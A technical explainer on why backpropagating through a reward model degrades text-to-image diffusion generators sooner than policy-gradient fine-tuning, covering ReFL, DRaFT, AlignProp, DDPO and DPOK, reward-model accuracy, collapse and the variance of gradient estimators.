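# Why backpropagating through a reward model hacks it faster than policy-gradient fine-tuning in image generators

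## Image generators, learned rewards and reward hacking

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt, such as "a raccoon washing dishes", into a picture. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of captioned images, mostly from the web, so it learns to imitate what the web contains. Users usually want a narrower range of pictures, ones that are attractive, match the prompt and show the right number of fingers. Researchers try to close this gap by fine-tuning the generator, which means training it further toward a new goal. In this case, a second network, called the reward model, scores each picture, and fine-tuning shifts the generator toward pictures that score higher.

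Two families of methods fine-tune an image generator to raise a reward model's score. Direct backpropagation, which includes ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp, computes how the score would change if the picture changed slightly, and carries that gradient back to the generator's weights. Policy-gradient fine-tuning, which includes DDPO and DPOK, uses only the score itself, and makes the steps that led to a picture more or less likely according to how well the picture scored. Direct backpropagation raises the score many times faster. Researchers have also reported that it sooner produces ruined pictures that the reward model rates highly and a person would not.

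### The denoising chain

Most of the generators in this research are diffusion models. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) divides the method into two processes, one that gradually adds noise to a real image and one that learns to remove it. During training, the network receives a noisy image and learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, a program called the sampler starts from pure random noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing some of the noise each time. This sequence of steps is called the denoising chain.

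Much of the work on reward fine-tuning uses Stable Diffusion 1.x, a family of open models that run the denoising chain on a compressed version of the picture called the latent. The chain typically has about 50 steps. The latent has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, and the finished 512 × 512 colour picture has 48 times as many. A separate network, the decoder, expands the last latent into pixels.

Write $x_t$ for the latent with $t$ steps still to go, so that $x_{50}$ is pure noise and $x_0$ is the finished latent. At each step the network $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, takes in the current latent, the prompt $c$ and the step number, and puts out an estimate of the noise. The sampler uses that estimate to guess the finished latent,

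$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)}{\alpha_t},$$

and then goes only part of the way there, by mixing a smaller dose of the estimated noise back in:

$$x_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sigma_{t-1}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t).$$

The fixed numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set how much picture and how much noise a latent holds at step $t$. The same weights serve at every step, so a small change to them acts on the picture 50 times over. (In practice the sampler also runs the network without the prompt at each step and exaggerates the difference between the two estimates, a trick that goes by the name of classifier-free guidance.)

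This recipe, DDIM sampling, is deterministic once the initial noise is drawn, so the same noise, prompt and weights always give the same picture. Ancestral sampling is stochastic. At each step, the network's estimate sets the centre of a bell curve, and the sampler draws the next latent at random from that curve. Each draw has a probability that can be computed, and policy-gradient methods work by changing these probabilities. Direct backpropagation doesn't need them. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) introduced DRaFT in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. They used 50 DDIM steps and got similar results with ancestral sampling.

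### Four reward models

A reward model is a network trained to score images, usually as a stand-in for human preference. Four of them recur in the experiments.

The simplest of these learned rewards is the LAION aesthetic predictor. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes how LAION, the group behind the largest open image collections, trained small models to predict people's answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" Each model takes an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the image, from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The training data came to about 400,000 ratings, according to *Collaboration Between LAION and the Stable Horde* (Thoukydidis and hlky). The prompt is not part of the input, so a picture of a cat gets the same score whether the user asked for a cat or a bicycle.

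The predictor's scores also have biases. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), an audit of the predictor, found that it gives high ratings to images from websites that independent artists and photographers use. Images whose captions mention women were more likely to pass a cutoff score of 6.5, and images whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people were more likely to fall below it. Fine-tuning a generator to raise this score also tunes it toward these biases.

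The other three learned from comparisons. Annotators look at two or more pictures for the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and training adjusts the reward model $r$ until the difference between two scores predicts the choice:

$$P(x_1 \text{ preferred to } x_2) = \frac{e^{r(c,x_1)}}{e^{r(c,x_1)} + e^{r(c,x_2)}}.$$

A score from such a model has no meaning on its own. It only puts pictures in order.

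*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced HPSv2, a large version of CLIP fine-tuned on 798,090 choices that 57 hired contractors made between pictures from nine generators and some real photographs. The score measures how closely the image's embedding aligns with the prompt's. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) introduced PickScore, which starts from the same size of CLIP and uses the same kind of loss, but was trained on data from a web app whose users typed their own prompts and chose between two results. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often favours a better-looking picture than plain CLIP does, and that this picture sometimes matches the prompt less closely.

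Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, had trained annotators rate pictures for alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking them. Their model rests on BLIP, a different vision-language network. (Clark and colleagues describe it as a fine-tuned CLIP model, which is a mistake, and one that matters below.)

Wu and colleagues tested all four on two sets of pairs that people had already judged:

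| Reward model | Input | Built on | Human data | Correct on ImageReward's test pairs | Correct on HPSv2's test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | image | CLIP (ViT-L/14) | about 400,000 ratings | 57.4% | 76.8% |
| HPSv2 | image and prompt | CLIP (ViT-H/14) | 798,090 choices | 65.7% | 83.3% |
| PickScore | image and prompt | CLIP (ViT-H/14) | 583,747 examples | 62.9% | 79.8% |
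| ImageReward | image and prompt | BLIP | 136,892 pairs | 65.1% | 74.0% |
| One person predicting another | image and prompt | | | 65.3% | 78.1% |

The 83.3% is probably a little high, because Wu and colleagues chose their training settings by accuracy on that same test set. Still, the better reward models predict a person's choice about as well as another person does, which on ImageReward's pairs means getting roughly a third wrong. The aesthetic predictor does surprisingly well on HPSv2's pairs for a model that doesn't see the prompt, which suggests that people made many of those choices on looks alone. Kirstain and colleagues found that it did no better than guessing on PickScore's own test set.

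All of these test images came from cameras or from generators not tuned toward these scores. The table has no figure for how well a reward model ranks the strange images that a generator produces after thousands of updates toward that model's score.

The score's accuracy also depends on the denoising step. Xu and colleagues applied ImageReward to the predicted images $\hat{x}_0$ along a 40-step chain, for one prompt and many starting noises. Every prediction scored low up to step 15. Good images began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, but the scores reliably separated them from bad ones only after step 30.

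### Reward hacking and collapse

Reward hacking occurs when the score keeps rising but the images stop improving, or get worse, by the standard the score is meant to measure. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Janus-Pro, an autoregressive generator with no denoising chain, using reinforcement learning on several rewards. When the reward was HPSv2's score, the score rose and the colours intensified until the pictures were garish and unrealistic. Tennis rackets were bent into impossible shapes, people had extra limbs, and in one picture a human body had merged with a bear's head. The distortions appeared with every reward they tried, including object detectors that check whether the requested objects are present.

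Collapse is the form of reward hacking in which the generator makes nearly the same high-scoring image whatever the prompt or noise. Clark and colleagues saw it when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward, using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. The animals looked better at first, but later the generator kept producing one kind of high-scoring picture.

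The reward score does nothing to prevent this loss of variety. The usual objective is the average score over all the pictures the generator makes, and the reward model scores each picture separately. If one picture scores higher than every other, the generator gets the highest possible average by making only that picture. If the reward model also takes in the prompt, the best average comes from making one picture per prompt. Variety has to come from the pretrained generator's tendencies or from an extra term in the training objective.

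### Checking one reward model with another

Reward hacking raises the score by definition, so a rising score is not enough to detect it. People can judge the images, but that is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore often use a cross-reward check, in which they train on one reward model and score the images with another that was not used in training.

Clark and colleagues published an example of such a check. On HPSv2's benchmark prompts, the untuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 averages 0.2695. Fine-tuning it on HPSv2 with one variant of DRaFT raised the average to 0.3467. Fine-tuning on PickScore instead produced a bit less than a quarter of that gain, with an HPSv2 average of 0.2875. Part of the shortfall is presumably overfitting to PickScore, but part may be because the two reward models learned from different people with different tastes. The check can't separate these two causes.

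A worse problem is that the second reward model may share the first one's flaws. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), an audit of the same four models, points out that all but ImageReward have a CLIP backbone. HPSv2 and PickScore are even more closely related, since both are fine-tuned copies of the larger CLIP. If CLIP is insensitive to some defect, both may well be too, and checking one against the other would then miss it.

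Hong and colleagues measured one such blind spot using 202 pairs of pictures, one with visible artifacts and one without. They counted how often each reward model gave the clean picture the higher score. HPSv2 did so 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The aesthetic predictor did so only 42% of the time, so it preferred the damaged picture more often than not. ImageReward did better, at 68%. The set is small and the researchers curated it themselves, but their training results are consistent with it. When they trained on HPSv2, the aesthetic predictor's score also rose while the pictures became less realistic. PickScore did not rise steadily. The verdict on that run would therefore have depended on which second model was used to check it. A second score is a useful warning if it stalls or falls while the first rises, but only weak reassurance if it rises too.

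### LoRA and the KL penalty

Nearly every experiment uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the pretrained weights $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$. A layer that used to compute $W_0x$ then computes $W_0x + BAx$. Training only $A$ and $B$ saves memory. After training, multiplying $BAx$ by a number between 0 and 1 moves the generator part of the way back to its pretrained state.

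The KL penalty acts during training. It charges the model for moving its output distribution away from the pretrained model's, so that the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(c,x)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}\right),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the distribution of the generator in training, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ that of the pretrained one, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they part. For a diffusion model, as Clark and colleagues implement it, this comes down to the squared difference between the noise estimates of the two networks.

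### Three explanations

Backpropagating through the reward model is faster than policy-gradient fine-tuning, but it also reportedly ruins the pictures sooner. One possible explanation is that the reward gradient, which is the direction that raises the score fastest, may lead toward a flaw in the reward model instead of a picture people would consider better. A method that uses only the score would find such directions less easily. Hong and colleagues note that earlier work on policy gradients proposed this hypothesis. If it is right, direct backpropagation should produce worse pictures than policy gradients even at the same score.

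Another possibility is that the reward model is at fault and the choice of method hardly matters. On this view, any optimiser that keeps raising a flawed score will eventually produce the same bad images, and direct backpropagation gets there first. The gap between the two families of methods should then disappear when they are compared at equal scores instead of after equal amounts of training.

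Or the damage may come from how people have set up direct backpropagation. Methods differ in how many denoising steps they backpropagate the reward gradient through, and some train without a KL penalty or any other constraint to keep the generator close to its starting point. If so, changing the steps the gradient passes through or adding a constraint could keep images sound at reward scores that would otherwise come with damage, while still using the reward gradient.

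## How backpropagation and policy gradients turn a reward into an update

The three explanations disagree about what the reward gradient does to a generator, so it helps to see how each family gets from a score to a change in the weights. Both families try to raise the same quantity, the average score of the pictures that the generator makes:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(c, x_0)\,\right].$$

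The average is over the prompts $c$, the starting noise $x_T$ of a $T$-step denoising chain, and any noise the sampler adds along the way. To keep the formulas short, $r$ includes the decoder, so $r(c, x_0)$ is the score of the decoded image. Clark and colleagues use this objective for DRaFT, and Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) use the same one for DDPO in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*.

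Training raises the average reward $J$ by gradient ascent. It computes the gradient $\nabla_\theta J$, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises $J$ fastest, and moves the weights a small step that way. This gradient is hard to compute because the weights don't appear in the reward model and affect the average only by changing which pictures the generator makes. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) surveys methods for estimating such gradients in statistics, finance and machine learning. Some methods differentiate the path from the weights through the sample to the score, and others differentiate the probability of the sample.

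Both derivations start from one step of a stochastic sampler:

$$x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t) + s_t z_t.$$

Here $\mu_\theta$ is the centre of the bell curve, $s_t$ is its width, and $z_t$ is a fresh draw of standard random noise. DDIM sampling is the special case $s_t = 0$.

### The pathwise gradient

Suppose the sampler draws all its random numbers in advance. The finished latent is then an ordinary function of the weights, and the random numbers come from bell curves that don't depend on the weights. The derivative can therefore move inside the average:

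$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\, r\big(c,\, x_0(\theta)\big)\right].$$

The same weights act at every step, so the chain rule gives one term per step:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\cdot\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_{t-1}}\cdot\frac{\partial \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t)}{\partial \theta}\right].$$

From left to right, the factors measure how the score responds to the finished latent, how the finished latent responds to the latent at step $t-1$, and how that earlier latent responds to the weights. Backpropagation computes them in this order, starting at the score and working back through the reward model, the decoder, and then the denoising steps from last to first.

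The middle factor is a product with one matrix for each remaining step. For the last step it is the identity, but for the first of 50 steps it multiplies 49 matrices. If these matrices tend to stretch their inputs, the product can become very large, and Clark and colleagues found that gradients sometimes exploded when they backpropagated through the whole chain.

This estimator needs a reward with a usable derivative. The four learned reward models are neural networks, so they all have one.

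### ReFL

Xu and colleagues published the earliest of these methods alongside ImageReward, under the name ReFL (Reward Feedback Learning). Each reward update has four steps:

1. Pick a prompt, draw the starting noise, and choose a step $t$ at random from the last 10 of the chain's 40 steps.
2. Run the chain from pure noise down to $x_t$ without keeping any of the information that backpropagation would need.
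3. Run the network once on $x_t$, this time keeping that information, and jump straight to the predicted clean latent $\hat{x}_0$.
4. Decode $\hat{x}_0$, score it, and backpropagate from the score to the weights through that single run of the network.

Since $x_t$ counts as a constant, the formula for $\hat{x}_0$ gives a gradient with only one term:

$$\nabla_\theta\, r(c, \hat{x}_0) = -\frac{\sigma_t}{\alpha_t}\cdot\frac{\partial r}{\partial \hat{x}_0}\cdot\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)}{\partial \theta}.$$

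The reward model therefore scores only a prediction of the image that the full chain would have produced. Xu and colleagues restricted $t$ to the last ten steps because ImageReward's scores for these predictions became reliable only there.

ReFL also has a built-in restraint. Every update adds the ordinary pretraining loss on real captioned pictures, from a set of 625,000 that LAION's aesthetic score had helped to select, and gives the reward term a weight of only 0.001. Xu and colleagues added this to stop the generator from overfitting quickly. (They print the reward loss as a multiple of $\mathrm{ReLU}(r)$, which equals $r$ when $r$ is positive and zero otherwise. Minimising that as written would push good scores down, so the working version presumably flips the sign first.)

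They report that keeping only the gradient of the last step made training very unstable and gave bad results, so they chose $t$ at random. Clark and colleagues, however, later found that the last step alone gave them the best results for the computing time. The two groups used different reward models and chain lengths, and Clark and colleagues trained only LoRA weights, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

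### Memory

Backpropagating through more steps takes more memory, because the backward pass needs the values that every layer computed on the way forward. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports that ordinary training of Stable Diffusion on one picture at a time takes about 20 GB of graphics memory. A chain of 50 steps is in effect a network 50 times as deep, and would take about 1 TB.

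In the same year, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) chose a policy gradient for *DPOK* because of this problem. They judged that differentiating through the chain would use too much memory and might be numerically unstable.

Prabhudesai and colleagues reduced the memory needed for their method, AlignProp, in two stages. First, they used LoRA to train about 800,000 weights instead of 800 million, which halved memory to about 500 GB. Gradient checkpointing then cut it to 15 GB, which fits on a single graphics card. Checkpointing discards most of the forward values and recomputes them when the backward pass needs them. Clark and colleagues also used both techniques, and kept only the latent that enters each denoising step. Fifty latents of 16,384 numbers take up about 3 MB per picture. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that checkpointing doubles the computation in a training step.

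### DRaFT and its variants

With memory use under control, DRaFT applies the pathwise formula. It generates an image with 50 DDIM steps, scores the finished image, and backpropagates the gradient through the last $K$ steps. Plain DRaFT sets $K = 50$.

DRaFT-$K$ uses a smaller $K$, the truncation length. The chain runs as before, but at step $K$ the program marks the latent $x_K$ as a constant, so no gradient flows further back. This keeps only the last $K$ terms of the sum. The shortened sum is no longer an unbiased estimate of $\nabla_\theta J$, because it leaves out how the weights affect the picture through the earlier steps. But it takes less compute and avoids the long matrix products. With $K = 1$ the program doesn't need checkpointing.

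DRaFT-LV (for "low variance") is a refinement of the $K = 1$ case. Producing one picture takes 50 runs of the network, and DRaFT-1 learns from only the last of them. DRaFT-LV gets more out of the same picture as follows:

1. Take the finished latent $x_0$ and treat it as a constant.
2. Add a little fresh noise to bring it back to the level of the last step, $x_1 = \alpha_1 x_0 + \sigma_1 \epsilon$.
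3. Denoise it again with one run of the network, score the result, and compute the reward gradient.
4. Repeat this $n$ times with different noise and add the gradients to the original one.

Clark and colleagues found that DRaFT-LV with $n = 2$ noised copies of each image was about twice as efficient as DRaFT-1, for about 10% more computation. Each set of copies comes from a single image, so averaging over them reduces the noise from the last step but adds no information about other images.

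Clark and colleagues present ReFL, DRaFT, DRaFT-$K$ and DRaFT-LV as one algorithm, with the point where the gradient stops as the main difference. In this common form, ReFL restricted to the final step is the same as DRaFT-1, since the last step of DDIM lands exactly on the predicted clean latent. The pseudocode contains a slip. Its last line reads $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the reward and $\eta$ is the size of the step. That update would lower the score. Raising it takes a plus sign,

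$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta g,$$

and the text of the paper does describe the procedure as gradient ascent.

### AlignProp

AlignProp also runs a 50-step DDIM chain and scores the finished picture, but for each update it draws a new $K$ uniformly at random from 0 to 50. Prabhudesai and colleagues first backpropagated through the full chain every time, which soon led to collapse. They found that the early steps determine most of a picture's content, but with a small fixed $K$ those steps never receive a gradient. They chose the range from 0 to 50 because people preferred the resulting pictures.

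AlignProp presents its random backpropagation length $K$ as a way to reduce the bias that truncation introduces, but its gradient as written is still biased. Later steps in the chain are more likely to fall inside a draw of $K$, so averaged over many updates, the weight on a step's term falls linearly from about 1 at the end of the chain to almost 0 at the start. To remove the bias, the formula would have to divide each term by its probability of inclusion, which it doesn't do. AlignProp is best understood as DRaFT with weights that increase toward the later steps, plus some extra randomness from one update to the next.

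### The score-function gradient

Policy-gradient methods begin from the same $J$ but write the average as an integral over whole denoising chains, each weighted by its probability:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \nabla_\theta \int p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)\, r(c, x_0)\, dx_{0:T} = \int r(c, x_0)\, \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)\, dx_{0:T}.$$

For any one chain, the reward is now a fixed number, and only the chain's probability depends on the weights. This integral is not yet an average over samples, but the rule for differentiating a logarithm, $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, makes it one. The probability of a chain is the probability of its starting noise multiplied by the probabilities of all its steps, so the logarithm is a sum. The starting noise doesn't depend on the weights and drops out:

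$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(c, x_0) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\right].$$

Statisticians call this the score-function estimator, and reinforcement learning researchers usually call it REINFORCE. "Score" here is an old name for the gradient of a log-probability and is unrelated to the reward model's score. Fan and colleagues prove that the estimator is valid for diffusion models under mild continuity conditions.

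Each step of the sampler draws from a bell curve, so its log-probability is $-|x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta|^2 / 2s_t^2$ plus a constant. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \frac{1}{s_t}\, z_t^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t)}{\partial \theta}.$$

To make a step more likely, training moves the centre of the bell curve toward the point where the random draw landed. The update multiplies that move by the score of the finished picture, so the network becomes more likely to repeat steps that led to a high score. The formula doesn't use the derivative of $r$. Because it contains $1/s_t$, it needs a sampler that adds noise and is undefined for DDIM, which adds none.

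The policy gradient is a sum of terms, one for each denoising step, so a program can compute the gradient for one step, add it to a running total, and free the memory before starting the next. Black and colleagues did this over all 50 steps, but *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which includes DDPO as a baseline, reports that memory limits kept it to two denoising steps. A DDPO baseline may therefore perform poorly partly because its sum covers fewer steps.

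### DDPO

DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization) treats the denoising chain as a series of decisions. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current latent. The action is the next latent, and the policy is the Gaussian distribution from which the sampler draws it. The reward is zero until the last step, when it equals the score of the final image.

Black and colleagues contrast policy gradients with an older approach, reward-weighted regression, which generates pictures, gives higher weights to the better ones and trains on them with the ordinary denoising loss. This approach treats the whole picture as a single action. The picture's probability is an integral over every denoising chain that could have produced it, which can't be computed, so the denoising loss only approximates it through a bound. Policy gradients instead use the probability of each denoising step, which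 can be computed exactly.

In one iteration, DDPO makes 256 pictures and scores them. The simpler variant, DDPO-SF, then makes a single update with the formula above. DDPO-IS makes four updates, each on 64 of the pictures. After the first update, the pictures come from slightly outdated weights. Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each step's term by the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)},$$

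which exceeds 1 when the new weights make that step more likely than the old ones did. The correction becomes unreliable when the two sets of weights drift apart. DDPO therefore borrows a safeguard from PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and maximises

$$\min\Big(\rho_t A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\Big),$$

where $A$ is the normalised score of the picture. Once the ratio has moved past $1 \pm \varepsilon$ in the direction that $A$ favours, that step stops contributing to the gradient. Black and colleagues needed $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, which is very small by the standards of reinforcement learning. The clip limits how far one batch of pictures can move the weights away from the previous batch's weights. It doesn't hold the model near its pretrained state, and over hundreds of batches the model can move a long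 way.

The normalisation also matters. The average of $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ is zero, because probabilities always sum to one, so subtracting a constant $b$ from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[r\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta\right].$$

Such a constant is called a baseline, and a good one makes the estimate much less noisy. DDPO keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the scores for each prompt, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. A picture of an ant is then scored relative to other pictures of ants, not pictures of lions. Unlike the subtraction, the division makes DDPO optimize a slightly different objective from $J$, because it gives prompts with closely bunched scores as much influence as prompts with widely spread ones.

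GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a newer method related to DDPO, doesn't need a running average. It generates a group of images for the same prompt and compares each image's reward with the group's mean. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) covers both methods.

### DPOK

Fan and colleagues developed DPOK at the same time as DDPO and derived the same gradient. Their addition is a KL penalty. Ideally it would compare only the finished pictures, but their distribution involves the same integral over chains that made reward-weighted regression inexact. They proved that the divergence between the pictures is never larger than the sum of the divergences at the separate steps:

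$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0 \mid c)\big) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\big)\Big].$$

The proof uses the fact that two processes are at least as easy to tell apart from all their steps as from their end results alone. The right-hand side is easy to compute because both bell curves at a step have the same width $s_t$, so their divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by $2s_t^2$. DPOK multiplies the sum of these divergences over all steps by a weight and subtracts it from the reward. Because the sum is an upper bound, it can also penalise changes along the chain that cancel out in the finished picture.

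The exact gradient of the penalised objective has an extra term, because changing an early step changes the latents the chain reaches later and so the penalties at those later steps. Fan and colleagues left this term out to save computation and found that the method worked well without it.

In their single-prompt experiments, they weighted the reward by 10 and the penalty by 0.01. Each round produced 10 pictures and made five gradient updates, with importance ratios clipped using the same $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ as in DDPO. After 20,000 pictures, the model had received 10,000 updates.

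DPOK can also use a stronger baseline than DDPO's average score per prompt. It trains a second network to predict the final score from the current latent $x_t$, then subtracts that prediction. This removes the part of the score that earlier steps had already determined, so the remainder depends more on the current step. On the prompt "A dog on the moon", this baseline raised the final ImageReward score from 0.86 to 1.51 in the same training set-up.

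The published recipes differ in more than the estimator:

| Method | Picture that the reward model scores | Denoising steps that receive a gradient | Restraint in the basic recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | one-step prediction | one of the last 10 (of 40) | pretraining loss on real pictures |
| DRaFT | finished picture | all 50 | none |
| DRaFT-$K$ | finished picture | last $K$ | none |
| DRaFT-LV | finished picture and $n$ re-noised copies | the last, $n + 1$ times | none |
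| AlignProp | finished picture | a random number, up to 50 | only the random $K$ |
| DDPO | finished picture | all 50 | clipping, batch by batch |
| DPOK | finished picture | all | KL penalty and clipping |

For example, DPOK uses a KL penalty and DRaFT does not, so comparing them mixes the effect of the gradient estimator with the effect of the penalty. If DRaFT's images degrade sooner, the missing penalty could be the reason.

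### Same average, different noise

If both estimators work on the same stochastic chain and include every step, they have the same expectation. Mohamed and colleagues describe both as unbiased, which means that each is right on average. For a diffusion model, one step is enough to see why. Hold $x_t$ fixed, and let $f(x_{t-1})$ be the average final score of all the pictures that could follow from $x_{t-1}$. In both estimators, the last factor is $\partial \mu_\theta / \partial \theta$, and they differ only in what multiplies it:

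$$\text{pathwise: } \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla f(\mu + s z)\right] \qquad\qquad \text{score-function: } \frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}\left[z\, f(\mu + s z)\right].$$

Integration by parts against the Gaussian density turns one expression into the other, provided that $f$ is smooth and doesn't grow too fast. A policy gradient therefore estimates the average slope of the reward by sampling images and scoring them, without differentiating the reward.

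With the same chain, the same steps and unlimited samples, direct backpropagation and a plain policy gradient would make identical updates and exploit the same flaws in the reward model. If they produce different images, the cause must be noise in their gradient estimates or a way in which the practical methods depart from this ideal. DRaFT and AlignProp use DDIM, which adds no noise after the start of sampling. Most backpropagation methods truncate the gradient, and DDPO clips its probability ratios and rescales its rewards.

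A policy gradient also works with rewards that have no ready derivative. Black and colleagues, for example, used the picture's file size after JPEG compression as a reward. For another reward, they used a vision-language model to describe the picture and then measured how well the description matched the prompt. Clark and colleagues argue that many such rewards have differentiable versions or approximations, and that a policy gradient discards useful information whenever a derivative exists.

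The pathwise estimate usually, but not always, has much lower variance, meaning that it scatters less around the true gradient from one batch to the next. Mohamed and colleagues plotted the variance of both estimators for simple functions of one random number and found that the ranking depended on the function. For example, if the reward is $\cos(kx)$ and $x$ is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the pathwise estimate of the gradient with respect to the mean is $-k\sin(kx)$, and its variance grows roughly as $k^2/2$ when $k$ is large. The score-function estimate multiplies $\cos(kx)$, which lies between $-1$ and 1, by standard normal noise, so its variance never exceeds 1. Backpropagation is therefore noisier when the reward oscillates rapidly, but less noisy when the reward changes slowly over the range of the sampling noise, and this advantage grows with the number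 of dimensions.

### The variance in numbers

A simplified version of one denoising step shows how large the advantage can be. The sampler draws a point $x = \mu + s\epsilon$ in $d$ dimensions, where $\epsilon$ is standard noise. Training adjusts the centre $\mu$, which is currently zero. The reward is $a \cdot x$ for a fixed unit vector $a$, so the average reward is $a \cdot \mu$ and its true gradient with respect to $\mu$ is $a$.

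The pathwise method differentiates $a \cdot (\mu + s\epsilon)$ with respect to $\mu$ and gets $a$ for any noise $\epsilon$. The estimate therefore has zero variance, and one sample is enough.

The score-function method multiplies the reward, $s\,(a \cdot \epsilon)$, by the gradient of the log-probability, $\epsilon / s$. The noise width cancels, and the estimate is

$$g = (a \cdot \epsilon)\,\epsilon.$$

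Its mean is $a$, as it should be. To find its variance, split $\epsilon$ into the component $u = a \cdot \epsilon$ along $a$ and the $d - 1$ components at right angles to it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,|g|^2 = \mathbb{E}[u^4] + (d-1)\,\mathbb{E}[u^2] = 3 + (d - 1) = d + 2,$$

and subtracting the squared length of the mean, which is 1, leaves a total variance of $d + 1$.

With the 16,384 dimensions of Stable Diffusion's latent and the 256 pictures in one DDPO batch, the averaged estimate still has a total variance of $16{,}385 / 256 \approx 64$, while the true gradient has a squared length of 1. The cosine of the angle between them, which would be 1 for a perfect estimate and close to 0 for a random direction, is about

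$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 64}} \approx 0.12.$$

A small move along the estimate raises the score by about 12% as much as a move of the same length along $a$. The rest of the motion is in directions unrelated to the reward. Raising the cosine between the estimate and $a$ to 0.9 would take about 70,000 samples.

The toy understates the variance of a policy gradient without a baseline, because its reward averages zero. Adding a constant $b$ to every reward leaves the true gradient unchanged but adds $d\,b^2/s^2$ to the variance. Real scores are far from zero. Black and colleagues report that untuned Stable Diffusion averages 5.95 on the aesthetic predictor for the prompt "wolf", with a standard error of 0.03 over 50 pictures. That implies a standard deviation of only about 0.2 for single pictures, so the mean is nearly 30 times the spread. In the toy, a reward like that would multiply the variance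 several hundred times and make the estimate almost pure noise. Subtracting a baseline removes the constant and returns the variance to the toy's original figure. In a real denoising chain, a learned baseline like DPOK's can reduce the variance further, since it also removes variation from earlier steps.

In other respects a real network should do considerably better than the toy, which has to estimate 16,384 unrelated numbers. A generator applies the same weights all over the picture, at every step and for every prompt, so a change to the weights moves thousands of latent values together, and each value doesn't need its own estimate. If the weights could move the centre $\mu$ in only 100 independent directions, and $a$ lay among them, then $d$ would be 100 and 256 samples would give a cosine of about 0.85. AlignProp's LoRA has 800,000 weights, far more than the latent has values, but the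 number of independent directions could be much smaller because many combinations of weights hardly change the output or change it in nearly the same way. The true cosine for DDPO is probably well above 0.12, but how far above is unknown because nobody has measured the effective number of directions in these experiments.

DDPO also reduces gradient noise by training with AdamW, which follows a moving average of past gradients. With momentum set to 0.9, this average carries about as much information as 19 separate batches. If the true gradient barely changed over that period, the cosine in the toy example would rise from 0.12 to nearly 0.5.

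The 50 denoising steps help less than one might expect, because each picture yields 50 noise draws but only one score, which depends on all the draws together. If every step shifted the latent by the same adjustable amount and the reward stayed linear, the 50 draws would add up to one larger draw, and the cosine would be the same as for a single step.

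## How much faster backpropagation raises the score, and how soon it collapses

Researchers measure the speed of reward fine-tuning in reward queries, gradient updates or hours. In a reward query, the reward model scores one picture. A gradient update changes the weights once, and may use four pictures or several hundred. Hours depend on the hardware. A method that needs far fewer pictures doesn't necessarily need far fewer updates, so a claimed speed-up is hard to interpret without its unit.

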